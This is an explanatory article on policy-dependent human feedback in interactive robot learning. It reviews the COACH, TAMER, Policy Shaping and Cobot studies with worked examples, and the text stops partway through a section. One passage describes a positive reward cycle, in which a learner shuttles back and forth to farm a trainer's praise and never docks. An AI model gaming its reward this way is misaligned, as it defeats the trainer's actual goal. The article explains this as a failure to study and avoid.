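# Human feedback that depends on the robot's current policy

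## How people train robots with feedback, and what the independence assumption says

A person can teach a robot by watching it work and responding to what it does. They might praise or blame it, push its arm, take over the controls, or choose between two attempts. A learning algorithm uses the responses to change the robot's behaviour. Many designers of these algorithms have assumed that a response shows only how the robot's action compares with the behaviour the person wants.

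Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a hall to its charging dock, and there is a patch of wet floor on the direct line. It can drive through the water, take a long dry route by the left wall, or take a short dry route by the right. On this run it turns left. One trainer, who has watched it drive through the water all morning, praises the turn, while her colleague, who has watched it go right all morning, marks the same turn down. Both want the robot to end up taking the short dry route, and their feedback differs only because they have come to expect different behavior from it. The layout is loosely based on a task in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), in which people trained a virtual dog to test whether their feedback depended on its current behavior.

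### States, policies and values

The trainer is the person who gives feedback, and the learner is the robot or software agent that changes in response. A state, s, describes the learner's situation at one moment, which here means the positions of the robot and the water. An action, a, is what the learner does next. The learner's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions, where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The target behaviour is the policy the trainer wants the learner to end up with.

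In ordinary reinforcement learning, a learner improves by trial and error. A programmer defines a reward, which is a number for each step, and the learner tries to make the total as large as possible. Usually a discount factor makes later rewards count for less. When a person teaches the robot, there may be no programmed reward, but concepts based on reward are still the clearest way to explain what the person's feedback on an action might mean.

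Two of them matter here. Q(s,a) is the total future reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. V(s) is what it can expect from s if it simply follows its policy, so it is the average of the Q-values, each weighted by how often the policy picks that action. The advantage is the difference:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The advantage function measures how much better or worse an action is than the baseline V(s), which is what the current policy achieves on average from the same state.

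In an invented example, the robot in the hall earns 10 points for reaching the dock, loses 1 for each metre it drives and loses 10 for entering the water. The direct line is 4 metres, the left route 8 and the right route 5. If there is no discounting and the robot always finishes a route it has begun, Q is −4 for going straight, 2 for turning left and 5 for turning right.

If the policy is to go straight nine times in ten and left otherwise, V is −3.4, and the left turn has an advantage of 5.4. If the policy is to go right nine times in ten and left otherwise, V is 4.7 and the advantage of the same turn is −2.7. The value of the turn itself is 2 in both cases; the baseline has moved underneath it. (In most tasks Q moves too, since it counts what the learner will do after the action, and that also depends on the policy.)

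MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH, a learning rule that treats feedback as advantage, on the further claim that people's praise and blame follow the advantage. The two trainers in the hall could judge by different baselines without either of them computing anything as exact as an advantage.

### What trainers give

Evaluative feedback is praise or blame for something the learner has just done. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) distinguishes binary critique, which needs only a plus and a minus button, from scalar critique, where the size of the number also matters. Systems encode this feedback differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used −1, 0 and 1, with 0 for when the trainer gave no feedback.

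People also respond late, usually by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds according to MacGlashan and colleagues. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so a click could arrive 6 to 24 decisions after the one it was meant for.

A correction is a change the trainer makes to the robot's motion while the robot acts. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the person takes hold of a moving arm and guides it onto a different path. Algorithms that learn from such corrections assume the new path is better than the old one by some objective the person has in mind. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes an influential line of this work, begun by Bajcsy and colleagues, in which the robot treats each push as evidence about the person's hidden reward function and revises its estimate as it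 goes.

In a takeover, the trainer temporarily takes control of the robot. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, describe the usual cycle, in which the learner drives while an expert watches, takes the controls when the learner errs, and hands them back when it is safe. This yields two kinds of data, the expert's actions during the takeover and the decision to step in. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) defines that decision as a function of the state, the robot's action and the action the human would have taken. The function returns 1 if the human steps in and 0 otherwise.

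Comparisons ask less of the trainer, who sees two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, use the standard formula for such choices, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(X) is the score that a reward model gives to stretch X, then

P(X preferred to Y) = exp(r(X)) / [exp(r(X)) + exp(r(Y))]

When two stretches have equal scores, the person is equally likely to choose either. If one stretch scores a point higher, the person chooses it about 73 per cent of the time, and with a two-point lead, about 88 per cent. The learner uses many such choices to estimate the scores that best explain them.

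### The assumption, stated

Write f for whatever the trainer gives. Feedback is policy-independent if, for every policy π,

P(f | s, a, target, π) = P(f | s, a, target)

The equation means that once the state, the action and the target behaviour are known, knowing the current policy does not help predict the feedback. Feedback is policy-dependent if the equation does not hold. For a takeover, f is the decision to step in or stay out. For a comparison, two stretches of behaviour replace the single state and action. The terms come from MacGlashan and colleagues, whose preprint lists three established methods for learning from praise and blame (TAMER, SABL and Policy Shaping) that make the independence assumption.

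The independence assumption is weaker than it may look. It allows noise, because only the probabilities of feedback have to stay fixed. A trainer who clicks the wrong button one time in ten satisfies it, provided the error rate does not vary with the policy. It also allows one kind of relative judgement. A trainer who scores the left turn at −3 because the right turn would have been worth three points more is comparing the left turn with the target, which does not change.

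Feedback can also drift over time without violating the equation above. For example, a tired trainer may click less whatever the robot does. But the policy also changes over a training session, so a log of one session will rarely show whether fatigue or the changing policy caused a change in the feedback. To separate them, an experimenter has to hold the state and the action constant and vary what the trainer has seen the learner do before.

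There is a complication on the trainer's side. Nobody can look at a robot and read off π. As MacGlashan and colleagues point out, a trainer who wanted to give exact advantages would have to see inside the learner, and in practice estimates the policy from its actions. So the condition to add in the policy-dependent case is often the trainer's estimate of the policy:

P(f | s, a, target, estimated policy)

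The estimate can be wrong. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, note that a robot may update itself at every step while its teacher notices nothing until the change in behaviour is large enough to see. Feedback can therefore stay the same while the policy changes. They also reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots, and in three of them scripted gaze and responsiveness made teachers think the robot was adapting, although it learned nothing. The teachers still adjusted their timing and exaggerated their demonstrations, so feedback can also change when the policy doesn't.

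### Three routes from policy to feedback

A training log is a list of states, actions and responses. How often a particular combination turns up in it is a product of three factors:

P(s, a, f) = d(s) × π(a | s) × P(f | s, a, target, π)

Here d(s) is the state distribution, meaning how often the learner visits each state under the policy. The independence assumption concerns only the last factor.

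The policy always shapes the other two, because it determines what the trainer sees. Imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert, has long dealt with this. A learner trained only on the expert's demonstrations will eventually make a mistake that takes it somewhere the expert never went. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite the result that an error rate of ε on the expert's states can lead to as many as T²ε expected mistakes over T steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a hundred-step run could have as many as ten expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

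Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner drive, asks the expert for the right action in each state the learner reaches, and retrains on all the labels collected so far. The policy determines which states get labelled, but the label for a given state ("steer left here") is the same whether the expert or the learner brought the car there, so the assumption still holds. Likewise, as a robot improves, praise will make up a larger share of its feedback even if the trainer's standards never change, so counting praise over a session doesn't test the assumption.

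The assumption does fail when the policy changes how a trainer judges a given action, as with the two trainers in the hall. Ji and Chen suggest another example, in which a person helping an agent learn to search for an object may reward it early on for wandering about, then penalise the same wandering later, when they expect it to head for the goal. They support this hypothesis with plots in which the same person gave very different scores to similar-looking stretches of behaviour. The plots are weak evidence, because an inattentive trainer would also produce scattered scores, and they do not isolate the effect of the trainer's changing expectations.

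The independence assumption also fails when the policy changes whether and when the trainer responds. This especially affects corrections and takeovers, because the decision to act is a large part of the signal. Wang and colleagues observe that earlier methods assumed a threshold for how far a robot may stray before someone steps in. Some methods set one threshold for everybody and others set it by user or by task, but none let it depend on the robot's behaviour. In their experiment, people let a robot that usually failed stray further before correcting it than one that usually succeeded, at least when the robot's movements were easy to follow.

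Zhu and colleagues assume roughly the opposite. In their model, the expert adds up the cost of the learner's errors over a recent window of steps and takes over when the sum passes a threshold, α. If α is fixed, the rule is policy-independent, because the expert judges only the recent errors. But they raise α as the learner improves, reasoning that experts come to trust it to recover by itself, so the same errors can trigger a takeover early in training and not later. They built this rising threshold into the simulation rather than measuring it, and Wang and colleagues' result suggests the reverse, though it comes from arm-pushing in a laboratory rather than supervised driving. Both accounts are a problem for any method that treats silence as approval, because in both the meaning of silence depends on how the robot has been behaving.

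### Why designers keep the assumption

If a trainer judges by a fixed standard, every response is a noisy reading of one unchanging function, and machine learning is well suited to estimating such a function. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) explicitly assumes that the trainer's feedback comes from a hidden function H(s,a). The learner estimates H and chooses the action with the highest predicted score. Because H doesn't change, old feedback stays valid, so the system keeps it in a buffer and trains on it repeatedly. After fifteen minutes of training by a person, the agent played the Atari game *Bowling* better than its human trainers.

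A fixed standard also makes it possible to pool feedback from different people. Ji and Chen used stored feedback from 50 people, who each gave five or ten minutes of it per task. They fitted a reward model to each person's feedback and combined the models into one. But they distrusted scores given far apart in time, so they compared only stretches of behaviour that fell within the same five seconds, and assumed that the trainer's standard stayed the same for that long.

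Without the assumption, stored feedback needs more care. Arumugam and colleagues, whose system extends COACH, also wanted to reuse old responses, so they saved each action with the probability the policy gave it at the time. On replay, they multiply the update by the ratio of the action's current probability to its saved one. This corrects for how often the current policy would take the action, but not for the feedback itself, which the trainer may have given by comparing the action with how the robot behaved at the time. For example, praise for the left turn on the wet-floor morning still counts as praise long after the robot has learned to go right.

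This convenience is presumably why models that leave out the policy are still in use. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) models several kinds of human feedback as choices whose likelihood depends on the reward a person has in mind and how reliably that person chooses well, but not on the learner's current behaviour. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review from the same summer, accepts that evaluative feedback is policy-dependent and better represented as an advantage than as a reward. The same may hold for other signals that people define relative to current behaviour, but the review does not treat this as established.

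## Earlier studies of how people train agents, 2001 to 2019

Before anyone tested the independence assumption directly, several research groups recorded how ordinary people trained agents, and the records fit the assumption poorly. Over time, users of one agent gave it less feedback and players of a training game gave more, while people teaching a robot dinosaur changed how they spoke to it depending on how it had been doing. Most of the studies could not separate responses to the learner's policy from the effects of fatigue, boredom or practice, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to the policy.

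### Cobot's users go quiet

Cobot was a program that spent most of its time in the Living Room of LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people talk and act by typing commands. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi count it among the first reinforcement learners with a person in the loop. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describe how they gave it nine things to do on its own initiative. It could stay silent, start a topic of conversation in one of four ways, start a roll call in one of two ways, comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users who had not yet met. (A roll call is a LambdaMOO word game in which one person announces a sentiment and everyone who shares it joins in.)

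Every few minutes Cobot chose one of its nine actions. Users could type a command to reward or punish it, and it also counted customary gestures, such as a hug or a spank, as weaker rewards or punishments. It attributed any feedback that arrived before its next action to the action it had just taken.

Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and 254 users rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, about one in twenty. Among these users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer and only 15 gave it 50 times or more. The paper examines two of the most active users, User M, who responded to 594 actions, and User S, who responded to 69.

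Cobot kept a separate policy for each user and blended the policies of whoever was in the room. For most users the learned policy stayed close to random, but for M it chose roll calls 99 per cent of the time, and for S it chose social commentary 38 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for a random choice. Both policies closely matched the rewards M and S had given, so by that measure Cobot had learned what they liked.

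But the average reward per action fell over the five months, for M, for S and for users as a whole. Isbell and colleagues also plotted the amount of feedback regardless of sign, and that fell too, so the average dropped because users gave feedback less often, not simply because punishments had begun to cancel out rewards.

They gave two reasons. The first was that LambdaMOO's users prize novelty, so a feature that delights them at first may later irritate them. The second was that once Cobot seemed to be behaving as someone wished, that person saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish the occasional mistake. They regarded M and S as strong evidence for the second reason, but the evidence seems weaker than that. Cobot did serve M and S well by the end, but after five months they may also have grown bored with training it or just visited the room less. Separating these explanations would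 require comparing them with a user as keen as M for whom Cobot had failed to learn.

A drop in feedback affects a learning algorithm whatever its cause. Suppose a learner rates each action by its average feedback and counts silence as zero. A user who likes roll calls rewards one in five of them at first, for an average of 0.2. Once roll calls become routine, she rewards one in fifty, and the recent average falls to 0.02. She likes them as much as ever, but the learner now rates them a tenth as high and could rank them below an action she rewarded twice in the first week and hasn't seen since. A learner that updates only when feedback arrives would avoid this mistake.

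Feedback that appears to depend on an agent's policy can formally depend on the state, as the feedback from User O, another of Cobot's trainers, shows. O seemed to dislike roll calls especially when there had already been several, or when Cobot kept repeating the same one, so O's response to a roll call depended on recent roll calls. Cobot's description of the state included whether it had used the current roll call text before, and whether anyone had done a roll call since its own last one. By the formal definition, O's feedback varied with the state, so the assumption that feedback is independent of the policy could still hold.

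Designers could also do this deliberately by including more of the learner's recent behaviour in the state, so that the feedback for a given state and action depends less on the policy. But a larger state means the learner needs feedback in more situations, and feedback can be scarce. Cobot, for example, received feedback on just over 600 actions a month, spread over about 250 people.

### A kitchen robot gets more feedback as training goes on

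In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal expected their trainers to lose interest too. They asked 18 people to play Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which the player teaches Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The game had around 10,000 states, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt.

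The players dragged the mouse up to send Sophie a positive message and down to send a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1. They could click on an object first to show that the message was about that object, but they could not tell Sophie what to do. Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method that keeps running estimates of Q(s,a), and it treated every message as reward. Players trained it for as long as they thought necessary and then earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake it could bake alone. All but one succeeded in teaching it. A software fault interrupted four sessions, so parts of the analysis cover only 13 people.

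Players gave feedback more often over the first three quarters of training, by the end of which many were sending about one message per action or more. The average over the whole session was 0.77 messages per action. Thomaz and colleagues attributed the increase to a change in how players understood Sophie. In interviews, players said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping, even though the robot showed no immediate reaction. This kind of Q-learner moves fairly randomly, and what it has learned shows only when it starts again after a failure, so many players described Sophie as learning in stages.

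The feedback rate did respond to the learner, but it apparently rose with signs that teaching was worthwhile, the opposite of the trend with Cobot. The two findings may be compatible, since people may give more feedback while they are discovering that it works and less once there is little left to teach. Thomaz and colleagues report the rising trend only for the first three quarters of each session, which excludes the period when Sophie was presumably closest to baking the cake unaided. Their players also trained for a single session and could earn money depending on the result, while Cobot's users were volunteers with other things to do.

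On average, 69.8 per cent of the feedback messages were positive. Most players already gave more praise than blame in the first quarter, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This counts against the researchers' initial suspicion that Sophie received more praise simply because it did more things right as it improved.

They suggest two other explanations. Players may have wanted to encourage the robot, and several said they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Or they may have stopped giving negative feedback because it seemed to have no effect, since a Q-learner does not visibly react to a negative number. If the first explanation is right, some of the praise was encouragement, not a judgement of the action. A later experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal supports this, because people who had a separate button for encouragement used the evaluation channel less to encourage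 the robot. If the second is right, the sign of the feedback depended on how the learner seemed to respond to criticism, which has little to do with how good the action was.

The instructions described messages about particular objects as feedback, but for eight of the players, fewer than half of these messages concerned the object Sophie had just used. Fifteen of the 18 at some point rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, to tell Sophie what to pick up next. An ordinary reinforcement learner applies such a reward to the robot's previous action, so a hint about the tray can strengthen a pointless turn to the left.

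Many players tried these object messages early on and then stopped, and in interviews many said that the messages "did not seem to be working". The algorithm did in fact ignore which object the player had clicked. Nobody had told the players this, but they worked it out from Sophie's behaviour and changed their feedback accordingly. A model that treats the trainer's feedback as a fixed function of state and action cannot represent this change.

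Thomaz and Breazeal later built several of these habits into the game. They gave players a proper way to offer guidance and had Sophie show what it was about to do. On MIT Media Lab's *Sophie’s Kitchen* project page, the researchers recommend that a learner reveal its intentions to its teacher, for instance by looking at the object it will use next. They also report that agents designed around people's teaching habits learned faster. But a robot that looks at a tray before reaching for it makes its policy easier to guess. If people do judge actions against what they expect of the learner, this transparency could make their feedback more dependent on the policy, and the independence assumption less accurate.

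### Talking to a dinosaur

Feedback given by mouse or typed command records little more than a number. *How people talk when teaching a robot* (Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues, 2009) examined spoken feedback instead. Participants taught a robotic dinosaur one to one, without a script, while it chose which toy buildings to knock down. The study measured the teachers' voices, particularly how much feeling they expressed.

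People varied the tone of their vocal feedback according to the robot dinosaur's past performance. They also spoke with intense feeling without being asked to, and responded before the robot had finished an action. The early timing seems to have been a general habit, like the Sophie players' hints about the tray, and it causes the same problem for a system that assigns every response to the last completed action.

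The finding about history is closer to policy dependence than anything in the Cobot logs, because it links people's responses to the robot's earlier performance as well as to the building in front of it. But a dinosaur that has done well so far is also more likely to be making a good choice now, so the finding does not show that history affects responses independently of the current choice.

Recording feedback as button presses loses the teacher's tone, which can show how her expectations change. If she says "good" with delight after three failures and flatly after three successes, a system with a plus button and a minus button stores two identical pluses. The recorded feedback can therefore look less dependent on the robot's policy than it was, although any change in how often teachers pressed the buttons would still show.

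### Tired, satisfied, or seeing fewer mistakes

MacGlashan and colleagues later noted that trainers had often given less feedback over time in studies that used policy-independent algorithms, including the Cobot study. They thought this decline was consistent with policy-dependent feedback, since people would naturally comment less as the agent improved. They conceded that fatigue would have the same effect.

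A log cannot separate a trainer's energy from how much help she thinks the learner needs, because it contains only the product of the two. Say she responds to 60 per cent of actions at the start of a session and 15 per cent at the end, a quarter of the original rate. This could happen if her energy dropped to a quarter and she thought the learner needed as much help as before, if she was as fresh as ever and thought it needed a quarter of the help, or if both halved.

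People who train agents can get bored. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier work in which learners constantly asked people questions, and some of the teachers reported that they had come to "turn their brain off". Most interactive learners let the trainer decide when to give advice, but the work is still repetitive. In the paper's own study, ten people judged an agent's actions and another ten recommended actions. Those who recommended actions were willing to help for longer and gave more advice in each episode. How soon people stop giving advice thus seems to depend partly on the kind of advice they are asked for, although the two kinds may also have produced learners of different quality.

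Feedback can also fall because the learner makes fewer bad moves, even if the trainer does not tire or change her standard. For example, a trainer who always responds to 80 per cent of bad moves and 10 per cent of good ones will respond to 45 per cent of all moves when half are bad, but only 13.5 per cent when one in twenty is bad. Her feedback has fallen by 70 per cent, yet the chance that she responds to any particular move has not changed. The learner's policy has changed only the mix of moves she sees, which is consistent with the independence assumption.

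This makes a falling total weak evidence even when tiredness can be ruled out. But if M mostly praised roll calls, Cobot's switch to them should have brought in more feedback from M, and the decline would need some other cause. The published totals do not show how much of M's feedback on roll calls was praise.

Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, went further by deliberately changing the learner. Knox had earlier devised TAMER, and the team wanted to know what makes people give more or less feedback. In each of two experiments, they measured how often people gave feedback and how well the agent learned to perform.

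The first experiment varied whether people believed they were teaching an agent or only critiquing a recording. This isolated the effect of the trainer's sense of having a pupil, a sense the Sophie players had described in interviews, but it did not test the effect of the pupil's skill.

The second study bears more directly on fatigue. When a trainer gave feedback less often, the agent began to act less greedily, meaning that it sometimes chose actions it believed to be worse. The trainers responded with more feedback, but the agents also performed worse. In the other studies, the learner's skill generally rose over time. Here the agent could get worse as the session went on, and a trainer who was merely getting tired should have kept giving less feedback. The result therefore counts against fatigue as the whole explanation for falling feedback.

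This result still does not establish policy dependence. An agent that acts less greedily makes more bad moves, so the trainer in the example above would also respond to it more often, even though her rates stay fixed at 80 and 10 per cent. A bored trainer may also become more attentive when something goes wrong. Knox and colleagues found that the rate of feedback can change with the learner's behaviour, but they did not show that anyone judged the same move differently.

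None of these studies separates all the possible explanations. The Cobot logs don't show whether a user was satisfied or bored. The rise in feedback to Sophie shows that fatigue did not dominate over the first three quarters of a session, but players were also learning how the game worked. The dinosaur study connects tone with performance history, but if a robot improves over a session, that history is confounded with time. Unlike the 2017 virtual dog experiment, none of these studies held the action fixed while varying what the trainer had seen before.

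### Is praise a payment or a message?

All of this leaves open what people think they are doing when they praise a learner. One possibility is that they mean praise as reinforcement, something pleasant that the learner will act to get more of. Another is that they mean it as communication, a way of telling the learner that it has just done the right thing. Mark Ho, Michael Littman, Fiery Cushman and Joseph Austerweil put these two accounts against each other in papers of 2015 and 2019. (Ho and Littman are also among the authors of the 2017 paper by MacGlashan and colleagues, so the two lines of work are not independent.)

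The accounts are hard to tell apart on a single action, as both predict praise for a good move and blame for a bad one. They come apart when feedback adds up over a sequence. Take the delivery robot from the wet hall and put it three metres from its dock on a dry floor, moving one metre at a time. Its trainer gives 3 points for each metre towards the dock, takes away 1 for each metre back, and gives 10 for the move that docks it. A robot that drives straight in collects

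3 + 3 + 10 = 16

and the episode ends. A robot that goes forward a metre and back again collects

3 − 1 = 2

and is where it started, free to do it again. Eight round trips bring in 16 points, as much as docking, and the ninth puts it ahead. If the robot's aim is to collect as many points as possible, and nothing stops it, it should never dock. This is a positive reward cycle, a loop that returns the learner to where it began with a net gain in reward. MacGlashan and colleagues cite Ho's 2015 paper, along with earlier work by Knox, for the finding that such cycles often appear when a learner treats human feedback as reward.

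Discounting can hide the problem. With a discount factor of 0.95, so that each later reward counts for 5 per cent less than the one before, shuttling for ever is worth about 21 points and driving straight in is worth about 14.9. With a factor of 0.9, shuttling is worth about 11.1 and driving straight in about 13.8. Sophie's factor was 0.75, which favours driving straight in by 10.9 to 5.1. But heavy discounting also makes a robot neglect a large reward that is many steps away. Cycles were less of a problem for Cobot because it had no destination, so an agent that went on doing whatever people rewarded was roughly what its users wanted.

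The trainer could also remove the cycle by taking away 3 points for each metre the robot moves back, so that a round trip earns no points overall. People who lean towards praise, as the Sophie players did, are unlikely to do this unprompted. If she means her feedback as a message, she has no reason to, because she has already told the robot correctly which direction is right and which is wrong. The robot gains points from the loop only because it adds up her comments as rewards.

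Ho and his colleagues used this difference to test the two accounts. In the 2015 paper, people trained a virtual animal, first by responding to isolated actions and then by training a learner over time. Someone who meant praise as reinforcement would have to avoid letting the animal gain net reward by repeating a loop of actions. The results of both experiments favoured the communication account. Three further sets of experiments in the 2019 paper also favoured it, and people in them were strongly inclined to use reward and punishment to communicate.

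A trainer could intend praise as an incentive but not notice that it adds up, since few people keep count of the rewards they give. This is hard to rule out in experiments where people judge isolated actions. Experiments where the trainer watches a learner change over time provide stronger evidence, because she has more of a chance to see where her rewards are leading. Neither kind of experiment shows that people never use praise as an incentive, and someone training a real dog with treats may well think about it differently.

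The communication account also gives a reason for feedback to fall. Suppose the robot is unsure whether its trainer wants the short dry route on the right or would be happy with any dry route, and considers the two equally likely. Suppose too that she is three times as likely to praise a right turn if the short route is what she wants. Each time she praises one, the odds in favour of the short route triple:

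| Praises so far | Robot's confidence in the short route | Gain from the latest praise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 75% | 25 points |
| 2 | 90% | 15 points |
| 3 | 96.4% | 6.4 points |
| 4 | 98.8% | 2.4 points |

The first praise is very informative and the fourth hardly at all. If clicking takes a little effort, and is worth it to her only for a gain of more than, say, five points of confidence, she will stop after the third. She stops because the robot has understood, not because she is tired or has changed her mind about right turns. Isbell and colleagues thought the same thing had happened with M and S.

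The same silence affects a robot that maximises reward differently. The robot had been rewarded for turning right and now gets nothing. If it counts silence as zero, its estimate of the turn's value gradually falls, and it may eventually try something else, at which point the trainer has to start again. A trainer who believed her feedback served as reward would have reason to keep giving it.

However, tapering alone does not show that people are communicating. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that in behaviour analysis, the discipline behind much practical work with reward and punishment, trainers learn to reduce praise for a good action gradually as the learner adopts it. Someone can do that while thinking of praise purely as reinforcement. The evidence for communication comes mainly from how people reward sequences of actions.

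On either account, the trainer needs some idea of what the learner already does. A person who stops praising right turns because the robot has mastered them is responding to her estimate of its policy, so the independence assumption fails if silence counts as feedback. The failure is limited, because she still praises right turns when she responds to them at all. An algorithm that ignores silence would learn the same thing from her early and late feedback, but more slowly from the late feedback.

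The two trainers in the hall disagree about the left turn in a different way, over the sign of the feedback. If feedback simply meant "right" or "wrong", its sign would be the same on both mornings, because the left turn is equally far from the target each time. For the sign to differ, the trainer must be comparing the turn with what she has come to expect.

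## TAMER, Policy Shaping and SABL, which assume that feedback is fixed

TAMER, Policy Shaping and SABL learn from records of only the state, the action and the trainer's response, so they cannot distinguish a trainer whose expectations have changed from one who keeps making mistakes. They differ in how they treat silence and in how quickly old feedback loses influence, so a change in the trainer's expectations harms each one differently.

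### TAMER learns to predict the trainer

TAMER stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, first tried it on the computer game Tetris. The agent keeps a model, Ĥ(s,a), which predicts the number the trainer would give for action a in state s. At each step it checks whether she has responded. If she has given a number h, it moves its prediction part of the way towards h:

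new Ĥ(s,a) = Ĥ(s,a) + α × [h − Ĥ(s,a)]

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the prediction moves. The agent then takes the available action with the highest prediction.

The formula above is for an agent with a separate prediction for each state and action. The Tetris agent instead used a weighted sum of 22 features of the board, such as the height of each column, so one response also changed its predictions for similar boards.

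TAMER does not add up future feedback, because Knox and Stone reasoned that a trainer has already thought about where an action leads when she responds to it. Ignoring future feedback protects the agent from positive reward cycles. The delivery robot that earned 3 points for each metre forward and lost 1 for each metre back would drive forward, because it would predict 3 points for going forward and −1 for going back.

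The independence assumption enters with the function that the agent tries to learn. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, write it as

H : S × A → ℝ

which means that H takes a state and an action and returns a number. The learner's policy is not an input. If the trainer gives the left turn 5 in the morning and −3 in the afternoon, H has room for only one value, and the model will end up somewhere between the two or at whichever came last.

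TAMER does not update its model when the trainer gives no feedback, since she may have stopped paying attention or be satisfied with what she sees. This rule fit the way nine people trained the Tetris agent. Their total feedback per game rose until the third game and then fell steeply, although the games lasted about as long as before. Most had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying that they did not think they could make the agent any better.

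By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while the other learning methods in the comparison cleared five or fewer. Some of those methods later cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

### Sharing out a late response

In Tetris the agent made less than one move a second, so it was usually clear which move a response was meant for. In *Mountain Car*, where a simulated car rocks back and forth to get out of a valley, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so it had taken several more actions by the time someone pressed a key.

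TAMER handles this with a probability distribution over how late the response is. The credit for each recent action is the probability that the trainer was responding to it, which is the area under the distribution over the time that action lasted. For *Mountain Car*, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a key press arrives just as an action ends, the last four actions get these shares:

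| How long ago the action took place | Share of the credit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds | 25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds | 37.5% |

The model's prediction for the key press is the average of its predictions for these actions, weighted by their shares. The model compares this average with the number the trainer gave and corrects its prediction for each action in proportion to that action's share.

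The distribution of delays is also fixed, whatever the robot has been doing. A trainer who has seen the car make the same mistake five times might press the key as soon as the sixth begins, or even before, as the people teaching the robot dinosaur sometimes did. TAMER gives no credit to anything that happened less than 0.2 seconds before the key press, so it would attribute the punishment to an earlier and possibly harmless action.

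### When praise weakens what it praises

MacGlashan and colleagues built a case to show how TAMER can go wrong. They wanted a wheeled robot to stay still whenever it could see a pink ball, and to move forward if it could see only a cylinder. They first showed it the ball alone and, when it stayed still, rewarded it with many quick presses, which the system added up into one large reward. Then they showed it the cylinder alone and taught it to move forward. When they showed it both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for staying, it moved forward.

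Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that, with both objects in view, the robot predicts feedback of 5 for staying and 3 for moving. It stays, and the trainer gives a reward of 1. If the step size is 0.6, the new prediction for staying is

5 + 0.6 × (1 − 5) = 2.6

which is below 3, so the robot moves. Nobody had praised it for moving with the ball in view. The 3 came from its lessons with the cylinder alone, which the model had generalised to a scene that also contained one.

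A smaller step size would delay the failure but not prevent it. With a step size of 0.1, the first mild reward lowers the prediction for staying only to 4.6, but the seventh lowers it to 2.9. As long as the trainer keeps giving 1, the prediction approaches 1, so any positive step size eventually brings it below 3.

MacGlashan and colleagues attribute the problem, roughly, to TAMER not treating zero as special. TAMER does skip its update when feedback is zero, so silence would have done no harm here. But when feedback is nonzero, the direction of the update depends on whether the feedback is above or below the prediction, not whether it is positive or negative. A reward of 1 when the model predicted 5 therefore lowers the prediction, as a punishment would.

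When a trainer eases off, TAMER's predictions fall if she gives weaker praise just as often, but not if she gives full-strength praise less often. Someone who naturally says "good" in a flatter voice once the robot has learned what to do would therefore cause trouble for a TAMER agent that measured her tone, but not for one that recorded every "good" as 1.

The researchers designed this scenario to expose the fault. They report that TAMER consistently failed in it, but this doesn't show how often ordinary trainers would encounter the fault. The fault also depends on the model subtracting its prediction from the feedback. For their simulations, they describe a simplified TAMER whose update, as printed, is just α times the feedback. Praise can never lower a prediction under that rule, so those simulations do not test this fault.

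### Policy Shaping counts approvals

In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) treated feedback as a label that marks an action as right or wrong. Their algorithm, Advise, counts the trainer's approvals and disapprovals of each action in each state and subtracts one from the other. Call the difference Δ, and let C be the probability that any one label is correct. Then

P(a is right in s) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

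If C is 0.8, each approval multiplies the odds that the action is right by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each disapproval divides them by 4. An action with four approvals and one disapproval has a Δ of 3, so the odds are 64 to 1 and the probability is 98.5 per cent. An action with no feedback, or with as many approvals as disapprovals, stays at 50 per cent.

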